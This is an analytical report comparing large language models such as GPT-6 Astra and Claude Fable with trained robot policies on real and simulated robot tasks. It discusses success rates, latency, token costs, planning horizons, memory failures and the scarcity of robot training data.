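RoboCurve was among the first to compare language models on real robot arms. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on the group's basic tasks in early September, and that both failed at tasks that needed fine precision. In the same group's tests, Astra succeeded in two of 20 attempts at a round puzzle piece.

Zhou and colleagues ran five tasks on a two-armed robot, with five attempts at each. Without an example, Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts:

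| Task on the real robot | No example | One example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grasp a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Insert a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Empty a cup into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The mango was longer than the gripper could open, so the gripper had to turn and grasp it across its short side without hitting the peach. Astra sometimes tried an impossible grasp and sometimes lowered the gripper into the peach. On the shelf task, it knocked over the whole shelf. The example made a large difference here, as it had in the group's simulated tests. With the cup, Astra sometimes kept trying to reach the objects inside until an example showed it how to pour them out.

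Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of Toropov's two object-selection tests, while a classical control program succeeded 30% of the time. The comparison does not include a trained robot policy.

### Progress by November

XDOF's 16 real-robot tasks give the clearest measure of change, because the company ran them with both GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The overall success rate more than doubled, to 41.2%. According to 量子位, XDOF used six identical robot stations and had people label missed grasps and collisions. The arms had no touch sensing.

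The biggest gain was in picking up bread with tongs, from 10% to 90%. Each task counts for a sixteenth of the average, so this one accounts for 5 of the 21.6 points of improvement. The rest came from many other tasks, including moving a potato crisp without crushing it and pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. These tasks require careful contact, which had been one of Astra's weaknesses. The gains show that language models can improve at careful contact, at least on jobs where the robot can stop between movements.

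XDOF's two figures measure how quickly one family of models improved, but they don't directly rank those models against trained policies. For a separate real-robot comparison, 量子位 cites Jiafei Duan of the National University of Singapore, who reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on RoboColosseum's ranking for a small, cheap arm within a day. (RoboColosseum and RoboColiseum are different projects.) By November 23, language models also held the top two places in the combined rating that accompanies Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

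OpenAI's lead over other language models is small on simple tasks with a real robot arm. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 78 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2. The OpenAI and Anthropic models can now do most of the tasks, so the test can't show much about which leading model is best, and Artificial Analysis is adding harder tasks.

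The humanoid test that Artificial Analysis published on November 25 is harder. After its practice attempts, each model gets ten scored attempts at each task, in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 points.

Results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The conveyor task repeats the same fitting movement, so practice and saved code may help a great deal, even though it sounds harder than loading a dish. Laundry changes shape each time the robot touches it. GPT-6.2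 Astra did spread out a T-shirt with two fixed arms in XDOF's test, so the difficulty with laundry probably comes from combining soft objects with a walking body and three-fingered hands.

### What the comparisons can bear

The simulators usually pause while the language model thinks, as they did in the tests by Berman and colleagues and by the Galbot team. RoboDojo counts simulated steps only for the robot's movements, so a conveyor belt presumably stands still while Astra decides what to do. This matters little for a cup on a table, but it makes a task easier when it involves a rolling ball or a person walking past. Tests on real arms avoid the problem, but most use objects that don't move by themselves.

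The language models also had the advantage of extra text on RoboDojo. Zhang and colleagues gave them a description of each task and the rules for partial credit, taken from the benchmark's public documentation. For the pick-up task, for example, the text states that the object must rise at least 10 cm. The scores for the 40 robot policies came from the public ranking, and the researchers did not rerun those policies with the same text. It might have done little for policies that had learned from short instructions. Still, Astra's average lead is only three points, and a small benefit from the text could account for it. The text is a much less convincing explanation for a gap like 31% against 2% on open-ended tasks, especially since GPT-5.5 had the same text and failed almost everything.

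Chance alone would typically move Astra's RoboDojo average by less than a point, because the average covers 2,100 attempts. But Zhang and colleagues ran each model with a single random seed, and they can't rule out that Astra had seen material about the benchmark during training. The 0.29-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra on RoboColiseum is too small to mean much. In Zhou and colleagues' real-robot tests, a robot that succeeds little more than half the time could still score five out of five on a task, so the figures for single tasks are only rough indications. The jump from 10 to 20 successes out of 25 is large enough to take seriously.

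The choice of robot policies may matter more than any of this. RoboDojo's ranking contains only public entries and omits the strongest models that robot companies have described, including Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5, Generalist's GEN-1.5 and Skild AI's S1. The only Physical Intelligence models in it are π0 and π0.5, and π0.5 came out in April 2025, a year before π0.7.

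## Latency and running cost

Most of the simulators in these comparisons paused while a language model computed its next move. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study by the Chinese company SenseTime and partners, reports that Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing its moves for each attempt on RoboDojo, where the standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion. A real robot would have to wait through that computation, and the waiting time would cost money.

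### What can wait

A delay does harm when something changes before the next command arrives. In the bridge-painting demonstration that Williams describes, the picture stays the same between strokes, so a pause only makes the job take longer. The same is true of most work by an arm bolted to a table. Berman and colleagues consider lab automation and light manufacturing already plausible uses for a language model.

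A standing humanoid is like a pole balanced on its end. If its centre of mass is 70 cm above the ankles, a small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.27 seconds (the square root of the height divided by gravitational acceleration). An uncorrected lean of 1 mm becomes 10 cm in a little over a second.

Many household jobs fall between these extremes. SenseTime and its partners built a simulated apartment whose clock keeps running while the model computes, and had Astra watch an egg frying. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The job didn't need fast reflexes, but a single decision took eight seconds, and the burner went off about 90 seconds too late, after the egg had charred.

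Waiting also causes problems for robots that can stand still. In the same group's real-robot tests, both attempts to collect flowers with a wheeled robot ended when a torso joint overheated. An operator held an emergency stop during every trial, and most trials could last up to an hour.

### Two different speeds

Control frequency is the number of commands the robot receives each second. Decision delay, or latency, is the time between an observation and the command that responds to it. A robot can have both a high control frequency and a long delay. On the obstacle course in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the robot followed motion targets at 50 per second, though Astra needed far longer than a second to write each batch of targets.

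A legged robot needs 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Berman and colleagues report that models running without a reasoning step produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. That is 200 to 400 times too slow, so the delay would have to halve about eight times. This would take eight years at one halving a year, or two years at one every three months.

The result is almost the same on the obstacle course. In its last run there, Astra needed 250 calls, averaging 39.86 seconds each, for 30 seconds of motion, which adds up to nearly 2.8 hours of computing. At one call for every 0.12 seconds of motion, Astra would have to answer about 330 times faster to keep up. Each answer described half a second of motion, so even if the robot had used every answer in full, the run would have taken 60 calls and 40 minutes. A planner trained for such courses took about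 0.08 seconds per plan, and its robot reached the goal in 13 seconds.

A humanoid can tolerate these delays if a fast controller keeps it upright. SenseTime and its partners had Astra steer a real Unitree G1 through the manufacturer's walking interface. The robot turned, approached its target and stopped in all three attempts, and handled an object successfully in two of three separate attempts at a table. Astra's reasoning took up about 90% of each run, and one attempt at the table took over an hour. When a trained network does the balancing, this is hybrid control, so the result supports a division of labour between general and specialised models.

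### Moving between looks

Action chunks let a slow model control a fast robot until something unexpected happens partway through a chunk. We can calculate how long the robot then takes to respond.

Call the decision delay D and the length of the chunk T. If the robot stands still while the model computes, an object that slips just after a camera image stays unnoticed until the next one, D + T later. The model then needs another D to respond, so the longest wait is

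T + 2D.

A robot policy with a delay of 0.1 seconds and half-second action chunks responds within 0.7 seconds. A language model with a delay of 10 seconds and two-second chunks can take 22 seconds to respond, even if the joints receive commands just as often.

The pauses disappear if the software requests each chunk before the previous one ends, but this works only when the chunk length T is at least as long as the delay D. A ten-second delay would therefore need chunks of at least ten seconds, and few insertions go as planned for that long. A robot controlled by a slow model can move smoothly through empty space, but near contact it has to stop and wait for the model to process a new observation.

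SenseTime and its partners tested several chunk lengths on RoboDojo. The last column of the table shows tokens divided by success rate, scaled so that the top row equals 1.

| How Astra controlled the robot | Success | Tokens (millions) | Relative tokens per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One movement per call | 15.6% | 2.6 | 1 |
| Always four movements per call | 11.4% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One to four movements, as Astra chose | 20.0% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
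| Reviewing π0.5's movements one at a time | 23.6% | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Reviewing π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Reviewing π0.5's movements, with notes made from demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 | 2.2 |

Astra succeeded more often and at lower cost when it chose the chunk length than when it made one movement at a time. Fixed chunks of four had the lowest cost per success, but almost nine in ten attempts failed. A failure in a simulator costs only its tokens, but on a real robot someone also has to reset the scene and sometimes replace what broke.

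### What a finished task costs

On the hardest tasks in the real-robot version of RoboDojo, the best language model fully completes one in ten attempts, according to Playground's November 2026 analysis. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens, or roughly three minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Failed attempts account for about nine-tenths of the cost.

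The Galbot Team's simulated RoboDojo runs give a similar figure. Artificial Analysis lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on input the provider has already stored. At those prices, the 50 attempts in which Astra worked alone cost about $1,440, or $110 for each of its 13 successes. The 50 attempts in which it supervised π0.5 cost about $830, or $35 for each of 24 successes. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* puts the surcharge for storing input at 25%, which would add a few dollars at most.

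Stored input makes up about three-quarters of the cost when Astra works alone, because it rereads the history of the attempt at every call. If each call adds 5,000 tokens of images and commands, Astra rereads nearly half a million tokens at the hundredth call and about 25 million over all hundred calls. Over fifty calls it rereads about 6 million, so halving the number of calls cuts the rereading to about a quarter, which is why longer chunks save so much. Shortening the history might save as much again. When Berman and colleagues kept only the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, just one model did significantly worse on LIBERO.

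A person is far cheaper. Someone earning $30 an hour who needs a minute for one of these tasks costs 50 cents, and $115 would buy nearly four hours of their time. Playground calculates that a 90% success rate would cut the price to about $12, purely by reducing failures. That is still 24 times the cost of the person, so each attempt would also have to become much cheaper.

A model with a high success rate can still be slow. In the SenseTime study, Astra succeeded more than 97% of the time on one set of long LIBERO tasks, but each attempt took nearly an hour and used about a million tokens, which cost roughly $1.

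Slowness alone is often tolerable. Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but notes that a robot can work 20 hours a day, or tidy a home while its owner is out. However, at 30 minutes per completed task, a robot would finish 40 tasks in a 20-hour day and use $4,600 in tokens, which few owners would pay.

### Faster and smaller general-purpose models

The quickest way to cut the delay is to let the model reason less. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 267 seconds to begin its answer at its highest effort setting and 3.3 seconds at its lowest, an 81-fold difference. However, the test used ordinary questions rather than robot control tasks.

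The effect of extra reasoning on robot performance probably depends on the model and the job. In the July tests by Berman and colleagues, it changed little for most models and sometimes made results worse. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception. Its score for steering a four-legged robot rose from 40 at its lowest reasoning setting to 54 at its highest.

Some smaller models are faster still. Before Astra came out, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 at 939 tokens a second, compared with Astra's 39. A gripper target might take 30 tokens, which Astra would write in 0.8 seconds and Mercury 2 in 0.03. The shortest delay listed before an answer was 0.35 seconds, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A model that quick could keep an arm moving with half-second chunks, but it would still be about 30 times too slow to balance a legged robot.

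A fast model is useful only if it controls the robot well. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra on simple arm tasks but much worse with a humanoid.

These figures come from different models and different work, so they don't give a rate of improvement. Prices have not fallen steadily either. OODA Loop reports that Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. If general-purpose models became fast and cheap enough, though, customers could use the product they already have, which would favour absorption.

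### Programs that run while the model computes

A language model can also write software that doesn't need to wait for the model. *VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how to choose which recorded demonstration to show a VLA, but a pilot study at the end replaced the VLA with Astra on a real two-armed robot.

Astra first wrote an executor, a program that stays connected to the robot, streams gripper targets 30 times a second and enforces safety stops. The researchers then froze this program for all attempts. During each attempt, Astra looked at the camera images and submitted one to three seconds of motion. The executor carried out the motion, and then Astra looked again.

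The robot therefore got a steady stream of commands even though the model answers slowly, but it still performed poorly. Astra put a square on a peg in one of five attempts with ten demonstrations to consult, and in one of five with none. It never finished sorting a set of items into containers. Macesanu and colleagues attribute the failures to slow responses and difficulty with fine control, such as choosing a grasp that suits an object's shape. The pilot covered only the easiest and hardest tasks in their set, so it gives little evidence about the tasks in between.

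When the square unexpectedly pushed the peg out of place, Astra detected the change and reached further. The peg stayed still while Astra computed, so the delay did no harm. An executor could respond to faster events if it contained rules for them, such as backing off when the force on the gripper jumps, but someone would have to foresee each event.

Toropov ran into that limit with a more complete program. Astra wrote the whole pipeline, including object detection and path planning, with one engineer in a couple of evenings, work that Toropov estimates used to take several engineers several months. The finished program ran without Astra, which avoided the $5 cost of each steered attempt. It succeeded 60% of the time on the easier of two tests. Most of its errors came from unanticipated cases, including clamps and other oddly shaped objects.

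Programs also suit repetitive jobs, such as the number-pad typing that Claude Fable 5.1 programmed a robotic hand to do. The hand pressed the keys far faster than the model could have chosen them. This solution favours absorption because a general-purpose model writes the software and no robot-trained network is involved.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. For robots, the large model would slowly perform a task many times, and the developer would keep the successful attempts. The small network would then learn to reproduce those movements from the camera images, much as a VLA learns from teleoperation. The recordings don't include the hours the large model spent computing, so the small network can act as fast as its size allows.

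Macesanu and colleagues suggest distilling the leading models into smaller language models that run locally. They haven't tried it, but SEAR did something similar when it trained π0.5 on examples from Claude Opus 5's programs.

The cost of training a network depends heavily on where its examples come from. On SEAR's cluttered tasks, the trained network did well when it had at least 300 successful examples. Astra working alone on the Galbot Team's tasks cost $110 per success, and at that price 300 examples would cost $33,000. A person who needed three minutes for each could record them by teleoperation in 15 hours, for $450 in wages. Training a network on examples from direct control therefore makes little sense for hard tasks at present prices, but examples from a program cost almost nothing once the program works.

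A slow teacher also limits what the student can learn from it. It can act only on scenes that stay still while it computes, so its recordings contain no quick catches or sudden corrections.

Under the product rule, a distilled model counts towards absorption if customers also use it for everyday work, and as a robot model if it is a separate version for robots. A network distilled for one job is a new specialised policy. If its owner has to call the large model again for every new job, the work is divided between the two models.

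### On the robot or in the cloud

If the model runs in a data centre, distance sets a minimum delay. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal to a data centre 1,200 km away and back takes 12 milliseconds. At 83 commands a second, that leaves no time for computing. Balance control therefore has to run on the robot or close to it, however fast the models become. For an arm that gets a new target every few seconds, the distance hardly matters.

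Leading general-purpose models are too large to run on a robot, but many robot policies are small enough. A ranking from Nvidia lists Cosmos3-Edge-Policy, with four billion parameters, as needing 9.2 GB of graphics memory. DreamZero, with 14 billion, needs two processors with 80 GB each. The smaller model succeeded almost as often, in 22.9% of attempts compared with 25.7% for the larger.

Robots that depend on the cloud also need a way to handle lost connections. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and an outage can stop every robot that relies on it at once. When the last chunk of actions runs out, an arm over a table can hold its position, and a humanoid can stand still if its balance controller is on board. Holding still is dangerous for a robot with a pan on a lit burner, so it needs onboard software that can at least turn off the heat and put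 the pan down.

A written program could do that in a known kitchen, and absorption could still happen. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot would probably need a small local model that can see and act by itself. The more jobs that model can finish without help, the less the robot needs the large one. If the robot's maker trained the small model on robot data, it could start as a safety backup and become the general robot model that Physical Intelligence and Skild AI are trying to build.

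## Planning horizon and memory

A system's planning horizon is the number of dependent steps it can complete before errors or forgetting make it fail. Putting a cup on a shelf takes about six steps, but clearing a kitchen table takes dozens, and the robot has to remember which ones it has done. If general-purpose models have a natural advantage anywhere in robotics, it should be on long tasks, since they already write long plans and programs, while most robot policies learned to copy short recordings.

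### How errors add up

Suppose a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The robot will finish the task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). To finish 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.5% per step, which means cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 0.5%.

Retrying changes the arithmetic. If the robot notices every failed step and tries it once more, a step is lost only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. Twenty such steps succeed 95% of the time, although the robot moves no better than before. More generally, let p be the chance that one try succeeds and n the share of failures that the robot both notices and can still undo. Then

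success over 20 steps = [p + (1 − p) × n × p]^20.

If a robot has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step of a 20-step task and can retry a failed step once, it finishes 79% of attempts when it catches four in five failures and 59% when it catches half. Halving the failure rate without any retries gives 60%, so catching half the errors is worth about as much as preventing half of them. The retry figures are optimistic, because a robot that misjudged the depth on its first grasp will often misjudge it again.

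*PLanAR* (Guo, Mai et al., 2026) tested on a real arm whether checking the results of its actions helps a robot recover when something goes wrong. The system describes each skill by what must be true beforehand and what should be true afterwards. After "pick up the apple", for example, the gripper should be holding the apple, and a vision-language model checks this in the camera image. The robot had to put three fruits in a bowl, and a person took the second one out of its grip and put it back on the table. Two versions without checks carried on as if they still held the fruit. The version with checks detected the problem, made a new plan and finished the task.

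Checking can also introduce errors. Sorting three objects requires six checks, so Guo and colleagues calculate that a checker that is right 90% of the time completes an attempt without a mistake only 53% of the time. Some of the models they tested were far less accurate than 90%. GPT-5.2 judged 58% of test cases correctly, and a typical mistake was to report an empty gripper after a successful grasp. Gemini 3 Flash judged every case correctly. The 53% figure is somewhat pessimistic because a false alarm may only lead to a repeated step, whereas a missed failure usually makes the task fail. Checks also take time, and for longer tasks the researchers kept only the final check.

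### Did planning fail, or movement?

On RoboDojo's eight long-sequence tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 8.25% of the time in September, compared with 32.25% for the robot policy G0.5. Fourteen of the 40 robot policies beat Astra. Most of Astra's successes came from classifying objects, which it completed in 56% of attempts. It put bottles into a dustbin in 10% of attempts and never finished the other six tasks, though it often got partway.

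Scores on the memory tasks were closer, at 38.67% for Astra and 47.44% for DM0.5. DM0.5 is an exception among robot policies, as the next-best scored only 12%. Its results also varied by task. It covered blocks correctly in every attempt but almost never imitated a sorting sequence, which Astra did in 36% of attempts.

The set-up gave Astra camera images from only the last two turns, which made remembering harder. Zhang and colleagues kept all the earlier text, including Astra's own notes, but any visual detail Astra hadn't written down was lost once the image was removed.

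Tests by SenseTime and its partners help separate planning from movement. Before each test, Astra studied ten demonstrations of the task and wrote itself notes and helper programs. It kept its interaction history during the test. If an attempt reached the standard step limit, the researchers let it continue for up to ten times that limit. The open-ended tasks had no demonstrations, so Astra used its notes from the other groups of tasks.

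| RoboDojo tasks | September test | With notes, standard limit | With notes, up to ten times the steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long sequences | 8.25% | 20% | 90% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 70% | 96.7% |
| Open-ended | 31% | 15% | 67.5% |

The last two columns rest on only five attempts per task, but the jump on long sequences is too large to be luck. The model, its notes and its attempts were the same, and only the time allowed changed. With more time, Astra succeeded on every attempt at six of the eight tasks, including the mahjong task it had failed 50 times in September. Extra steps would not have fixed a wrong plan, so Astra mostly seems to have known what to do and needed more tries, or more small movements, than the limit of about a minute allowed. The demonstrations supplied some of the planning, but they can't fully explain the improvement, because Astra also did much better on the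 open-ended tasks when it had more time.

On memory tasks, by contrast, most of the gain came before the extra time, so Astra had probably lacked information, either about what to remember or in the history available to it.

This result only partly favours the general model. SenseTime and its partners did not give G0.5 the same extra steps, which might have helped it too. An average long-sequence attempt under the extended limit also took more than three hours of computing. On real robots, where extra tries take time and can break things, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 simple pick-and-place trials but only 9 of 23 trials in which a wheeled robot had to navigate and search.

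### Losing track

Extra time can't fix some of the remaining failures, because Astra either missed them or could no longer undo them. In one attempt, Astra stored a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand, then pulled the headphones off when it went back to adjust an earcup. In another, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. It also tipped over a cup while pouring, and retrying could not put the liquid back. Each of these failures lowers n in the formula.

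Astra made several other mistakes in the simulated apartment where it let an egg burn. The egg burned mainly because Astra was slow, but other mistakes came from poor attention. Astra opened the refrigerator to put away the milk, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. While moving a book, it knocked other things off the desk and pushed the monitor out of place with the robot's elbow. It kept pushing the handle of a running tap that it needed to turn, until the sink overflowed. SenseTime and its partners describe a few such episodes rather than a success rate, but in them Astra consistently attends to the object in the gripper and loses track of the rest of the room.

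Visiting several places in order is harder still. On LHPR-VLN, a navigation test in which a robot must find two to four objects in a set order, Astra found 55% of the individual objects but completed only 21% of the sequences. This is roughly what we would expect if each search succeeded independently 55% of the time, which would give completion rates of 30% for two objects and 9% for four. Allowing ten times as many steps raised the completion rate only to 29%. The test moves on to the next object even if the robot stops in the wrong place, so Astra could not correct a mistake. The best of the trained navigation models in the comparison completed 2.4% of sequences, but Astra's routes came from a filtered set in which every target was visible along the way.

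### Planning from a map and walking round an office

Anthropic's July 2026 experiments with older models point to the same weakness. In one, Berman and colleagues gave each model a top-down map of an L-shaped hallway and asked for the complete list of movement commands for a four-legged robot before it took a step. The models had no camera and could not correct mistakes, so n was zero by design. Without practice, the models generally struggled. Claude Mythos Preview did well after one practice run and the Opus models after several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a trial, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned particular sequences and were not yet general planners.

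When Berman and colleagues cut most of the history from the kitchen tasks, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. A few models improved, perhaps because old and irrelevant material had been confusing them. The researchers always kept the opening turns because models that lost the first one forgot basic conventions and got stuck in loops. In these tasks, the current picture shows nearly everything that matters, such as whether the plate is on the stove, so the results don't show that robots can do without long memories. The current picture wouldn't show which drawers a robot has already searched, for example.

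Berman and colleagues asked models to steer a real four-legged robot once round an office hallway using only its camera. Every model failed, whatever aids the researchers provided. Some steered the robot past the opening where it should have turned. Others wrongly inferred that it had turned into the next corridor, and some overshot a turn and sent it back the way it had come.

Yet the most useful aid in simulation was simply telling the model which way the robot was facing, in degrees, which improved the score of every configuration tested. Ordinary robot software can supply that heading, and it can also keep a map, as HomeBody did. Conventional engineering may therefore solve part of the memory problem without a better model.

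### How robot models handle long tasks

Robot companies mostly handle long tasks by having a planner give the VLA one short instruction at a time. π0.7 can work this way, as did an earlier system, Hi Robot, according to Zhang and colleagues. The VLA then needs to succeed for only a few seconds at a time, and the list of finished instructions serves as a compact memory. The planner still has to detect correctly when each instruction is done.

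Another approach gives the policy itself a longer memory. GEN-1.5 has a 30-second memory, which is enough to recover from a missed grasp but not to recall a refrigerator door left open five minutes earlier. RoboTTT, a 2026 method, instead stores long histories in "fast weights", a part of the network that keeps changing while the robot works.

Policies trained on whole tasks can also memorise the order of the steps. On six LIBERO scenarios that involve two jobs in a row, π0.5 succeeded 83% of the time in the original order and never when the order was reversed. LiLo-VLA, which links short policies that each deal with one object, scored 78% in the original order and 85% in reverse. G0.5's lead on RoboDojo may also reflect memorisation, because the policies had training data for the long tasks. Memorising a sequence is fine in a factory but much less useful in a home.

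Longer chains of skills show the difference more clearly. LIBERO-Ultra-Long combines 9 to 16 skills, but its time limits allow at most 160 seconds of robot motion.

| System | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, with notes from demonstrations | 9–16 skills in a row | 82% finished |
| LiLo-VLA | 9–16 skills in a row | 44% finished |
| π0.5 | 9–16 skills in a row | 0% finished |
| GPT-6 Astra, with notes from training routes | 2–4 objects to find in order | 21% finished |
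| Skild AI's S1, shown one video | New tasks, some as long as ten minutes | 66% of steps, with a person correcting failures |

Astra's 82% success rate implies that each skill succeeded 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for LiLo-VLA. However, the interface gave Astra the order of the skills and the positions of the objects, so the test measured whether it could carry out a long plan it was given. Each attempt took nearly two hours of computing.

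BEHAVIOR, a set of full-length simulated household activities, requires the robot to do more of the work. Astra, again after studying demonstrations, succeeded 37% of the time. The best earlier system, Rondo, succeeded 14.8% of the time, and the best earlier language-model agent 5.3%. This is the strongest evidence that general models have an advantage on long tasks, but a robot that fails at almost two-thirds of its chores is still far from useful.

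BEHAVIOR's success criteria also allow the kind of forgetfulness seen in the apartment. Its bacon-cooking task requires only that all the bacon is cooked and the refrigerator is open. The robot does not have to turn off the stove, and burned bacon still counts as cooked.

### What a robot time horizon would need

For software work, the evaluation group METR measures AI systems by their time horizon: the length of task, timed on skilled people, that a system completes half the time. A single number like that would make robot forecasts much easier to state. One would give people and robots the same tasks, ranging from seconds to hours, and fit a curve such as

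success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If every step succeeds with the same probability, the 50% horizon is about 14 steps at a 95% success rate per step and 138 at 99.5%. By that reasoning, Astra's horizon would be 30 to 60 skills on LIBERO-Ultra-Long, well beyond the longest chain in the test, and about one object on LHPR-VLN. Both figures describe the same model, so a horizon estimate is meaningful only if it specifies the kind of step.

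Task length also has to be separated from difficulty. Plugging in a charger takes a person seconds, yet Astra failed in all 50 of September's attempts, while it often sorted a whole table of objects. A horizon fitted mainly to insertion tasks would therefore look far shorter than one fitted to tidying. The human baseline is also ambiguous, because a person folds a shirt much faster by hand than by steering a robot. The choice of baseline could change the horizon severalfold.

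A time-horizon measurement would have to keep the clock running while the model computes, and score side effects as well as the final state. SenseTime and its partners propose both. In their example, a robot asked for breakfast gets less credit if the food arrives late, and must close the refrigerator within a minute and switch off an empty burner within two. They also cite a benchmark by the company Vals AI in which the simulated physics already runs during the model's delays. Neither the proposal nor the benchmark by itself gives a horizon in minutes.

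The time and labour needed for testing may be the largest obstacle. If a robot succeeds in half of 50 attempts at a task, its true success rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. Testing one model on twenty one-hour tasks, with 50 attempts at each, would take 1,000 hours of robot time, and a person would have to reset the room after each attempt.

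## Data scarcity and what transfers from other data

Teaching robots is slow because, like testing them, it takes human labour. Developers of language models could start from text that people had already written for other reasons. A robot policy has to learn which movement goes with which camera image, and until recently hardly anyone had a reason to record the two together. To collect this data, someone has to steer a robot through folding a towel, or fold it while wearing sensors, and then repeat the process with another towel.

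### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, put a number on the difference. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model, a figure he credits to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Rough arithmetic gives a similar answer for text alone. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, reports that the biggest models learn from tens of trillions of tokens. For 20 trillion tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute,

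20 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 60 billion minutes,

which is about 114,000 years of reading without a break.

The largest teleoperation dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, collected in under a year. At that rate, he wrote, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up. He still described the shortage in those terms in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

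Data collection has become much faster, mainly because companies now record people as well as robots. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of the public datasets. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026) covers a training base with more than 150 robots, and *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) covers Nvidia's collection. Xiaomi (2026) and Generalist AI give their own totals. The OpenAI figure is Nomura's estimate of what the company has bought.

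| Data | How people recorded it | Hours | Years of non-stop recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROID | Steering robots remotely | 350 | 0.04 |
| AgiBot World | Steering robots remotely | 2,976 | 0.3 |
| π0's own recordings | Steering robots remotely | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Beijing training base | Mostly real robots | nearly 30,000 | 3.4 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
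| GEN-1 | Devices worn by people | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia's Human-1M | Head cameras and hand tracking | 1,000,000, of which 100,000 public | 114 |
| OpenAI's purchases | Not disclosed | about 10,000,000 | 1,140 |

In November 2025, Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours of recordings a week, or about 60 years of recordings each year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. Goldberg's date was therefore far too late as of 2026, but the gap would still be too large to close in practice if robots needed as much data as language models.

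At a round table that 虎嗅 reported in August, 彭湃, co-founder of the Chinese robotics company 酷哇科技, said that training-data targets such as a million hours are mostly converted from language-model token counts, and that nobody can yet confirm or refute them. In his example, a robot that drives 100 km on an empty road at noon may learn almost nothing, while one plastic bag at a busy market can reveal that its laser scanner and cameras disagree about what counts as an obstacle.

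Even the total number of hours is uncertain. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) cites an estimate that the world has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data, less than Generalist says it holds by itself. The same article reports that the startup 黎曼动力 trained a model on 232,000 hours and wants a million by the end of the year.

### Recording people instead of robots

Teleoperation records the motor positions of the robot that a policy will later control, which is exactly the data needed to train it. But it's slow, because every minute of data takes a minute of an operator's time, and even a cheap two-armed station costs about $20,000. Potter adds that operators usually feel nothing through the controls, which makes their movements clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. In the *HumanScale* data, 100 hours of teleoperation contained about 8,000 separate movements,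 compared with about 45,000 in 100 hours of people using their own hands.

A cheaper method is to have the person use a handheld gripper without the robot. The gripper records its position and how far it opens, in a form that a robot arm can copy. Xiaomi collected its 100,000 hours of data this way in more than 1,700 kinds of places, then added over 7,200 hours from real robots in homes.

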